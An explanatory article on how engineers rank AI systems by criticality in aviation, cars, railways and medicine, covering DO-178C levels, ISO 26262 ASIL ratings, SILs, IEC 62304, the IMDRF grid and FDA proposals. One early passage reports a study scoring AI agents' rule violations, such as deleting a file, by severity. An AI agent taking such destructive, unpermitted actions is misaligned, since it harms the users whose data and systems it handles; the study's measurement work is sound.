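# Ranking AI systems by criticality in transport and medicine, and putting safety work where failure costs most

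## What makes an AI system critical?

In safety engineering, criticality is how bad the consequences would be if a system stopped working or gave wrong output in a given use. Engineers in aviation, rail, road transport and medicine rank systems by it, and regulators ask for far more evidence about a system whose failure could kill than about one whose failure would only cause inconvenience. The practice developed around machinery and conventional software, where a programmer writes every rule. In machine learning, a training program instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers now use machine learning in self-driving cars, medical imaging, avionics and traffic control, so engineers have to extend the old ranking to software they understand less well.

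### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold or an autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command. Severity is how serious the harm from a hazard would be, regardless of how likely it is. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so a very rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both pose serious risk. No system has zero risk, so under this definition a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting.

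Severity and frequency need to be measured separately because an average combines them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a plain success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as one failure each. When they tested 15 AI models as agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), they scored the severity of rule violations separately from their frequency. They also left safety out of their overall reliability score, reasoning that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average.

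A system's criticality in a given use depends on the severity of the hazards that its failure can cause. Some severity scales count financial loss as well as harm to people. A briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduces the scale in the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, whose top category, "catastrophic", includes death, permanent total disability and monetary loss above $10 million. Someone who knows only that a hazard is rated "catastrophic" cannot tell which of these is at stake.

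Engineers therefore use three further labels. A system is safety-critical if its failure could directly cause death or serious injury. *Safety Critical*, from the electrical engineers' professional body IEEE, adds major damage to property or the environment, and notes that the label determines which standards a developer must meet. According to IEEE's *Mission Critical*, a system is mission-critical if the activity it supports cannot continue without it, and business-critical if its loss disrupts an organisation's operations, usually costing money. These categories overlap. The encyclopedia article *Critical system* gives a spacecraft's navigation system as an example of a mission-critical system. If the spacecraft carries a crew, the same software is also safety-critical.

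Assurance is the work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written around US defence policy, refers to "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will operate as intended within a defined scope. Regulators in several industries sort systems into assurance levels, which determine how much of this work a developer must do. A safety case is a document that brings the work together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* likewise limits its definition to a given application in a given operating environment. Having a safety case proves little by itself. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an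 independent review found its safety case worthless.

### Three ways to fail

An AI system can fail by stopping, by getting worse unnoticed while it keeps running, or by giving a wrong output in a particular case. Wrong outputs can occur even if the system's performance has not declined since its release. For example, a classifier that is right 97% of the time is still wrong 3% of the time.

A system that stops often does less harm than one that keeps running and does the wrong thing. Stopping causes downtime, when the system is unavailable and its users know it. Sommerville, in *System Dependability*, lists the effects of downtime as lost business, extra expense and, in the worst case, harm to people. But users who know that a system is down can do something else. Aviation engineers distinguish loss of function from malfunction and from unintended function (doing something nobody asked for),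 and Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than simple loss. Pilots who see that the autopilot is off can fly the aircraft themselves, but they may not know that they need to if it is following a bad sensor without any warning.

The word "silent" has conflicting meanings when applied to failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), which many engineers still use, calls a failure "silent" when the system delivers no output and "unsignaled" when no warning accompanies it. People who run AI services mean something close to the opposite by "silent". *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure behind language models, uses the word only for faults that pass every standard health check while the service drops parts of a conversation or substitutes a cheaper model. Here, "silent degradation" has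 the narrower sense given above, a fall in performance that nobody notices while the system keeps running.

When an AI system's performance falls without anyone noticing, it is usually because the people in charge are measuring something else. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks while the diversity of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. No standard metric in that study detected more than two of the seven failure modes Pandey examined. The evidence comes from language-model software, not from vehicles or clinics, so it shows that a degraded system can pass its checks but not how often this happens where people can be hurt.

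### Safe states, and systems that have none

How engineers handle a fault depends on whether the system has a safe state, which is a condition it can enter after a fault and in which the risk is acceptable. For a driverless car, this can be being parked off the road. An airliner at cruising height has no comparable state because it cannot stop where it is. It must be fail-operational, meaning able to keep performing its function after a fault, so it has to keep flying when some of its components do not work.

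Which protections are useful depends on whether a system can safely stop working. One common design adds a monitor, a simple and thoroughly checked program that compares the system's behaviour with its safety requirements and raises an alarm when it violates them. Other equipment then ignores the faulty output. As Rushby puts it, the monitor transforms malfunction into loss of function. This works well where loss of function is tolerable. Where it isn't, something else has to take over, and a needless alarm is itself dangerous. Most real systems combine the two cases. A driverless car, for example, has a safe state, but it has to steer and brake for some seconds to reach it, so those functions must survive the fault.

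### One classifier, three uses

Whether an image classifier is accurate enough depends on what it is connected to. An image classifier is a program that receives a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "pedestrian". The National Academies report that the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was 97.0% as of the end of 2024, and they compare this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The ImageNet figure is measured per picture, while engineers usually state the baseline per hour of operation, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

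| Use | The classifier stops | It silently gets worse | It gives a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting holiday photos | The owner sorts by hand, or waits | More pictures land in the wrong album | A sheep appears among the dogs |
| Warning a driver | The driver carries on without warnings | A driver who has come to rely on warnings gets fewer of them | A missed warning leaves the driver's own attention; a false one distracts |
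| Braking a car with no driver | The car must reach the roadside by other means | The car brakes late more often, with nobody at the wheel to notice | The car hits a pedestrian, or brakes hard in traffic for no reason |

An AI system's criticality depends on how it is used, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to determine it. The same classifier could be used in all three rows. In the first, a 3% error rate would put about 60 of 2,000 photos in the wrong place, which is not a safety problem. In the second, an attentive driver can keep a wrong label from leading to a collision, but in the third no one is there to do so.

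Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in critical systems, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety only makes sense in relation to an environment, because that is where all the hazards are. They say this is why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The eCFR's *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* likewise defines a "product" as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller, and calls parts and components "articles". Authorities do approve some articles separately, but such approval is still tied to a physical thing. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator's guidance, lets a developer depart from the usual software methods if the agency approves the alternative for a particular product or piece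 of equipment.

The rule comes from experience, which shows that many dangerous situations arise from unforeseen interactions between supposedly separate systems. Rushby cites a takeoff during which false signals from the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, led to the retraction of the slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. A review of either system alone could easily have missed the interaction. But he also considers the rule weak in one respect, because modern aircraft have so many interactions that a review of the whole aircraft may miss them too. He would like regulators to develop sound ways of assuring parts.

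The quality of the model still matters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare good general software practice to good metal, which every component should have whatever its purpose. In a second paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and firmly favour the second, because engineers need a specific purpose to work out the hazards and how much assurance they call for. They also describe some harms that arise from what a general-purpose model can do when it works perfectly, such as helping someone design a weapon. That danger is present wherever the model is used. Criticality, as engineers in transport and medicine use the word, is mostly about failure, so it fits such cases badly.

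### From the environment to the safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby break the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In simplified form, with an autopilot as the example, engineers:

1. describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the people involved;
2. state what the system must do to that environment, such as hold the altitude within a certain range;
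3. analyse the hazards, such as an uncommanded dive;
4. write safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail;
5. validate those requirements, checking that they deal with every hazard, including the ones that the remedies create (a fire suppression system can itself go wrong);
6. specify how the system will work;
7. build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements;
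8. assemble the safety case, which supports the decision to put the system into service.

Engineers repeat these steps several times because later steps reveal new hazards. Step 7 has an excellent record in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, although the methods are mostly code review, analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive. They trace the failures to step 5 and the steps that feed it. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function, where nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a fault in one sensor. They rate steps 3, 5 and 8 as the most difficult and failure-prone.

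Machine learning causes the most difficulty in steps 6 and 7, where aviation was strongest. Engineers can't write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. As the National Academies explain, training examples replace the written specification, so the verifier has no precise statement to check the program against. Engineers also can't inspect the inside of a large network to find what the examples failed to cover. Coverage itself is hard to define, because almost every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. A system used on streets will eventually encounter an image unlike anything in its training data, and existing methods are poor at detecting when this happens.

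Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot give very high confidence in a component, because that also requires understanding how it works inside.

Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many different products, pose a separate problem for steps 1 to 5. Their makers do not know the environment in which each product will be used, so they cannot list the hazards there. The company that builds a particular application has to do that work, and it still faces the problem with steps 6 and 7.

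Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the learned component with checks instead of relying on it. A driverless car might compare what its camera detects with readings from radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. This helps, but it is hard to say how much, because two components built differently may still fail in the same fog. A check on perception may also need machine learning, as they concede in their paper on systems engineering.

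### Who judges, and when

The developer judges criticality first, during design, because steps 3 and 4 cannot wait. In civil aviation, the manufacturer's engineers work out what would happen if each function failed and change the design accordingly. The regulator is also involved early. Rushby explains that when a manufacturer submits a new aircraft type, the FAA consults the manufacturer and then decides which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer proposes how to meet them. Reviews follow at set points in the software's development, and FAA-approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. Rushby admits that this can look like a conflict of interest, and reports the defence that insiders know their system better than an outsider could.

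The operator (the airline, hospital or fleet using the system) judges how critical it is before deployment and again whenever the use changes. A safety case should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, but only operators know whether their conditions match. If a fleet buys the classifier to warn drivers and then connects it to the brakes, the classifier moves from the second row of the table to the third, and the developer's judgement no longer applies.

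Engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it makes such decisions. Public tolerance also varies with the technology. People seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in the air, and Bloomfield and Rushby report, without citing a study, that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver.

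## How do engineers in transport turn the consequences of failure into a level?

Engineers in aviation, the car industry and the railways grade systems in a similar way. They list what could go wrong, judge how bad each outcome would be, and look up a level that determines how much assurance the developer has to provide. The industries differ in how they treat probability. In aviation, the severity of the outcome sets the level. Car makers also consider how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Railway and industrial engineers grade a protective function by how much risk it has to remove.

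### Aircraft: from failure condition to Design Assurance Level

For airliners, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document for manufacturers, describes the method. Engineers take each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned. Each answer is a failure condition, which the FAA sorts by severity into one of five classes. For all but the mildest class, the FAA limits the average rate at which the condition may occur. Engineers calculate this rate by dividing the number of times they expect the condition over the life of every aircraft of that type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

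The class also leads to a Design Assurance Level (DAL) for the software, from A to E. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is something the developer must show evidence for, such as full test coverage of the requirements. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, lists the number of objectives at each level.

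| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
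| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit | E | 0 |

The big jump in objectives is between Levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, and the two levels differ mostly in who checks the work and how strictly.

The probability in the third column applies to the failure condition, and DO-178C does not convert it into a failure rate for the software. Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but a mistake in software is either there or not. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing could once find such mistakes in simple systems, but that complex systems have too many possible states. It therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors, and the severity of a failure determines how rigorous that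 work must be. A comparison of safety standards for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, classes DO-178C and its automotive counterpart as process standards, which set no performance target for the finished product. Meeting Level A therefore shows a good deal about how the software was developed, but does not provide a measured failure rate.

British regulators derived the figure of one in a billion for Concorde in the 1960s, before nearly all the software it now applies to was written. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion. The FAA has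 kept the number because aircraft designed with it have had an acceptable record. But it treats the number as an aid to judgement, and does not accept a favourable calculation as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight. Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as one, so two computers that could both fail from the same cause do not satisfy the rule.

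The analysis also includes the human crew. If pilots will recognise a warning and the required action does not overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they will perform that action correctly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry's standard for the safety of electronics is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. It is voluntary, but Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that following it strengthens a manufacturer's position in a liability case. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

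- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people would be hurt, from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in that situation, from almost never to very frequently.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how well an average driver could still avoid the harm, from generally to hardly or not at all.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A is QM ("quality management"), which adds no special safety requirements to ordinary good engineering. Schildbach gives a shortcut for the standard's lookup table. If any rating is zero, the result is QM. Otherwise the engineer adds the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

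| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes fully at motorway speed for no reason | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The car bumps something while parking, with a driver at the controls | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | QM |
| The same bump, with nobody able to intervene | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |

In the motorway case, a car behind may hit the braking car at high speed, cars drive on motorways all the time, and the driver has almost no time to react. Parking is just as common, but the injury would be light and an attentive driver can press the brake. The ASIL table in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), adapted from the standard, agrees with the sums in all three cases. At the highest exposure, the S3 row goes from B to C to D as controllability gets worse, and the S1 row goes from QM to A to B.

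Two of the ratings are easy to misread. Exposure is the chance of being in the situation, not the chance that the electronics will fail. Severity covers only injury to people, so a parking bump that could only dent a bumper would rate S0 and get no ASIL. The S1 in the example means something like a bruised leg.

Only one of the 36 combinations of nonzero ratings gives ASIL D. Three give C, six give B, eight give A, and the other 18 give QM. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives brake light failure as an example of ASIL B and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as an example of ASIL A.

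The level depends heavily on how well the driver can control the event. If the driver can control it easily (C1), nine of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure are QM and none is above B. If nobody can control it (C3), only three are QM and the highest is D, even though the car's mechanical parts and the possible injuries are the same. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general once a vehicle no longer depends on a driver's attention, so that most of its safety goals get high levels.

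Assigning C3 everywhere is simple, but it gives a car with a second steering computer the same rating as a car without one, even though the first can cope with a fault much better. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) argues that controllability cannot apply directly to vehicles without a human driver. It proposes replacing controllability with "transferability", the probability that the vehicle hands control to a backup and reaches a safe state before the fault leads to harm. The classes run from T0 (a seamless backup) to T3 (no workable fallback).

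Shinde and colleagues also separate what the design promises from what tests support in a given place. A truck may have a dependable way to pull onto the hard shoulder, but that doesn't help where parked cars block it. If the evidence supports a class one step worse than the design promises, the developer has to qualify the claim, test more, or keep the truck off such roads. If it is two steps worse, the claim is invalid there unless the developer changes the design or the operating conditions. This approach keeps the logic of the old rating but moves the burden from driver to machine. It is still a proposal, and it doesn't set the pass marks for each class. Three of its six authors work for a maker of self-driving truck technology.

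### Trains and industry: how much risk to remove

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The railway standards use the same four levels. Engineers estimate the risk without the protective function, decide how much risk is tolerable, and assign the SIL based on the difference.

Suppose trains and cars would collide at an unprotected level crossing once in 10 years, and the authority tolerates one collision in 5,000 years. The barrier system then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2. Each further factor of ten raises the requirement by one level. For functions that work continuously, such as keeping trains apart, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

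| Level | Risk reduction, for functions needed now and then | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous functions |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If SIL 4 is not enough, engineers have to change something else, for example by replacing the crossing with a bridge. The level applies to a function in a particular setting. The same barrier motor and software could need SIL 1 on a farm track and SIL 3 on a busy road. A supplier who advertises "SIL 3 software" has therefore not said which function and setting the level applies to.

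*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262, unlike the IEC 61508 standard it adapts, merges the amount of risk reduction and the integrity of the system into a single step, the ASIL. That has worked for driver assistance, but for automated driving the paper separates them again so that engineers can see how much risk they started with and how much each measure removes.

Levels from different schemes do not convert exactly. Suppliers often compare ASIL D with SIL 3, and with DAL A or B, but ISO 26262 contains no official conversion. The scales also have different upper limits, so a failure that could kill one passenger gets the highest severity rating in a car but is "hazardous", one class below the top, in aviation. All three schemes also depend on people's estimates, which sometimes differ between assessors.

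### What a higher level buys

A developer who has to meet a higher level must do more checking and have more of it done independently. At the top levels of DO-178C, a requirement or a piece of code must often be verified by someone who did not write it. Rapita Systems counts 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A as requiring this independence, compared with 21 at Level B, 8 at C and 5 at D. Other published lists give 30, 18, 5 and 2, but all the counts rise steeply toward Level A.

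Testing gets stricter too. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage. If a decision depends on several conditions, such as "the wheels are turning" and "the aircraft's weight is on them", the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* gives an example of a decision with six conditions, which has 64 possible combinations but can satisfy the criterion with seven well-chosen tests. Level A developers must also examine the machine code, because the compiler that translates the program may add instructions that no programmer wrote.

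In hardware, a higher level usually means more redundancy and lower failure rates. Schildbach reports that ISO 26262 allows ten random hardware failures per billion hours for ASIL D, and 100 for ASIL B and C. Duplicating hardware works well because two working computers rarely break in the same hour. Duplicating software is less effective because a second copy of a program contains all the same errors, and even versions written by independent teams are likely to share some. The automotive standard therefore relies mostly on the process people use to write the software.

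### Splitting a function, or guarding it

Developing a whole car to ASIL D would be very expensive, so ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a requirement between components. Each component must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the components must be sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can then become two at B, or one at C and one at A. For example, a car has at least two headlights, so two lamps at ASIL A can together provide a function at ASIL B, provided one blown fuse does not put out both.

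Independence is also difficult to achieve inside a single computer. Schildbach explains that all the software on a shared computer must meet the highest level required of any part, unless the developer can show that the parts do not interfere with each other. That requires protecting each program's memory, guaranteeing its running time and securing its messages. Automated vehicles tend to put many functions on one powerful central computer, where it is hardest to show that the parts do not interfere.

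A requirement can also be divided very unevenly. A complex component developed to QM performs the function, and a simple monitor developed to ASIL D prevents it from doing harm. For the car that brakes for no reason, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) might decide when to brake, while a short conventional program cancels any hard braking that the radar data do not support.

The monitor may break weeks before engineers need it without anyone noticing. For such hidden faults, the FAA requires that, in the standard case, the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks not exceed one in a thousand. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check at least every 100 hours. If the main function fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the monitor is broken at most a thousandth of the time, the main function will fail dangerously while the monitor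 is broken at most about once in a billion hours. This last figure is valid only if the two fail independently.

The braking monitor can't help if the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no command to cancel. This may be acceptable with a driver on board. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was written mainly for this kind of system, which reaches a safe state when it switches off. A car with no driver needs a second way to detect the pedestrian and brake, and that backup can be nearly as complex as the original.

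### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

When a failure could be catastrophic, engineers can't skip the levels and just run the system until it proves safe, because it would take too long to show that such failures are rare enough.

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, and that it has run for n hours without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). If λ is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which the luck would have a probability of only 5%:

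e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and λ ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim only that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000 per hour. To claim a rate below one in a billion per hour, the engineer needs three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years with one machine. The table gives the time for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year.

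| Failure rate to show, per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These are the best cases. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need over 50% more hours. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the system in the meantime. Schildbach raises the second point and concludes that brute-force statistical testing will not work for automated vehicles.

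Testing is still useful. Engineers can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours by running a fleet for a few weeks, and they can combine two such components into something far more reliable if the two fail independently. ISO 26262 also lets a developer rely on a component's record in use instead of the full process if that record is long enough. For ASIL D, however, the record must support a rate below one incident per billion hours, which is the case in the last row of the table. When a rate is too low to test, confidence has to come from understanding how the system works and how it was built, and the assurance levels grade that evidence.

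### What learned components break

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. A learned component can run exactly as its developers built it and still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. An ISO 26262 analysis of lane-keeping systems published by NHTSA left out perception errors that did not come from faulty electronics, such as those due to poor light. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these errors. But according to *Risk Management Core*, that standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk, so the evaluation again depends on what a driver could do.

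The evidence for Level A is also much less informative for a learned component. Developers of conventional software trace each line of code to a written requirement, but a learned component has only its training data. The National Academies note that training data are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Coverage tests are also weak evidence, because a typical neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image. Testing it on a few images can run all its code while showing almost nothing about how it will treat the next one. For now, EASA restricts machine learning according to the assurance level of the function.

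Training can also favour common situations over rare ones, where many of the severe accidents happen, because a learning algorithm normally reduces its average error. The algorithm may also learn a coincidence in the data. The National Academies describe a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. They recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, requiring higher accuracy where errors would do more harm, and having a separate team collect its own data to check the result. This would restore some of the independence that DO-178C requires, but the specification would still be missing, and the committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

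Redundancy and monitoring give less protection when the backup also relies on machine learning. Two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same unusual vehicle, and under the FAA's rule that would count as a single failure. A monitor might check whether the car is still within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers planned for, such as daylight and dry roads. But if it uses a camera and a neural network to detect fog, it makes errors too. The National Academies add that developers cannot fully test a detector of unfamiliar objects before release, because they would need a representative sample of things nobody has thought of.

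The 3/n calculation is also less reliable, because it assumes that future conditions will resemble the test, while new vehicles, new signs and unusual weather keep appearing on the roads. The National Academies therefore want developers to keep collecting such cases and retraining the system on them. This is sensible, but each retraining changes the component, so strictly speaking its count of failure-free hours goes back to zero.

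## How is the criticality of clinical AI judged?

Most clinical software produces information, such as a risk score or an outline around a tumour on a scan, whereas an autopilot or a braking system acts directly on the aircraft or car. The software harms a patient only when somebody acts, or decides not to act, because of that information. Car makers also account for human intervention by rating whether a driver could still avoid an accident. But a driver can feel a car braking for no reason, while a doctor who sees "low risk" beside a patient's name may have no sign that it is wrong.

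Suppose a program for drug dosing suggests a dangerous dose once in 1,000 prescriptions. If doctors and pharmacists catch 95% of these, a dangerous prescription gets through once in 20,000. If they come to trust the program and catch only half, one gets through in every 2,000, which is ten times as many with the same software.

Medical regulators look at the patient's condition as well as the software's role, because software can harm someone who is already ill by delaying treatment. A person having a stroke, for example, loses brain tissue until they are treated, so a program that wrongly reports a clear scan can do great harm. How much harm depends on the disease and how soon it needs treatment.

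### Software classes under IEC 62304

The medical scale closest to aviation's is in IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software. It has three classes, and since an amendment in 2015 the class has depended on what could still go wrong after protections outside the software have done their work:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the outside protections keep the risk acceptable.
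- Class B: the risk is still unacceptable, but the worst possible harm is an injury that is not serious.
- Class C: the risk is still unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage.

When developers choose the class, they must assume that the software will fail. The class then determines how much work they must do and document. Class C developers must produce a detailed design for each unit of the program, which Class A developers can skip. Like DO-178C, IEC 62304 is a process standard, so meeting it does not show how often the program's advice is right.

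The outside protection can be hardware. If a program controls an infusion pump and a mechanical limiter makes an overdose impossible, the program may belong in a lower class than it would without the limiter. The protection can also be a clinical procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose, but unlike a limiter, a nurse may become less reliable by the end of a night shift. AI advice usually has only procedural protection, so its class depends on how far the developer can count on people to notice mistakes.

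### The international grid: condition and output

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a grid for categorizing software that is a medical device in its own right. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's output is to the decision about that patient. Category IV software has the greatest impact.

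| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. Software "drives" management if it helps clinicians with a diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency, or detects early signs of disease. It "informs" management if it only provides options or background information that nobody needs to act on soon. A program that diagnoses acute stroke from a scan is in Category IV, and one that collects reading material on hay fever is in Category I.

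The forum made one adjustment for who uses the software. If people without medical training use it for a serious condition without a professional's help, the developer has to classify the condition as critical, which raises diagnostic software from category III to IV.

The grid's column depends on intended use, which is the purpose and users the developer declares. Two identical programs can therefore get different categories if one company says its product diagnoses pneumonia and another says its product informs a doctor's diagnosis. The grid also doesn't account for wards where doctors follow the "informing" program nearly every time.

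In January 2025 the forum published another document on the subject, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, which also applies to software built into physical devices. Its main aim is for developers to describe their software fully, including who uses it, what data it takes in, and how its output fits into care, before they judge its risks. This should make it harder for them to rely on vague claims such as "supports the clinician", but the document does not supply a new grid of categories.

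### The American device classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three legal classes. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) labels them low, moderate and high risk. All devices must meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality. Class II devices usually must also meet "special controls" written for their type, which can include particular tests. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

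The FDA assigns a class to each type of device, and most new Class II products reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. A device with no such predecessor starts in Class III, even if it is harmless, unless the FDA agrees to place the new type in Class I or II. The class therefore depends on the history of similar products as well as the consequences of failure.

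Some software that influences serious decisions has no class because the law does not count it as a device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA updated its guidance on this distinction in January 2026. The agency considers whether the software supports or replaces a health professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. These criteria concern how much a person can check, so a program can meet them even if a patient's life depends on the decision.

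### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

Generative AI, which composes text or images in reply to open-ended requests, is hard to fit into a system with one class for each type of device, because the same chatbot may answer a question about a rash and then one about chest pain. On 18 August 2026 the FDA put forward a different way of judging such functions in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

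The paper has two axes. The activity axis covers what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on this axis.

| Position on the activity axis | Example |
|---|---|
| Information that directs no action | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
| Information that directs an action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
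| Action under a health professional's supervision | Starting a set of treatment orders that a clinician oversees |
| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing a drug with no clinician involved |

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, lists the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on this axis, since a mistake probably means a few more days of itching. Telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, because false reassurance could leave a heart attack untreated. Advice on changing a dose of basal (long-acting) insulin is also high, because too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The chest pain and insulin functions only give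 information, so they would look fairly safe on the activity axis alone.

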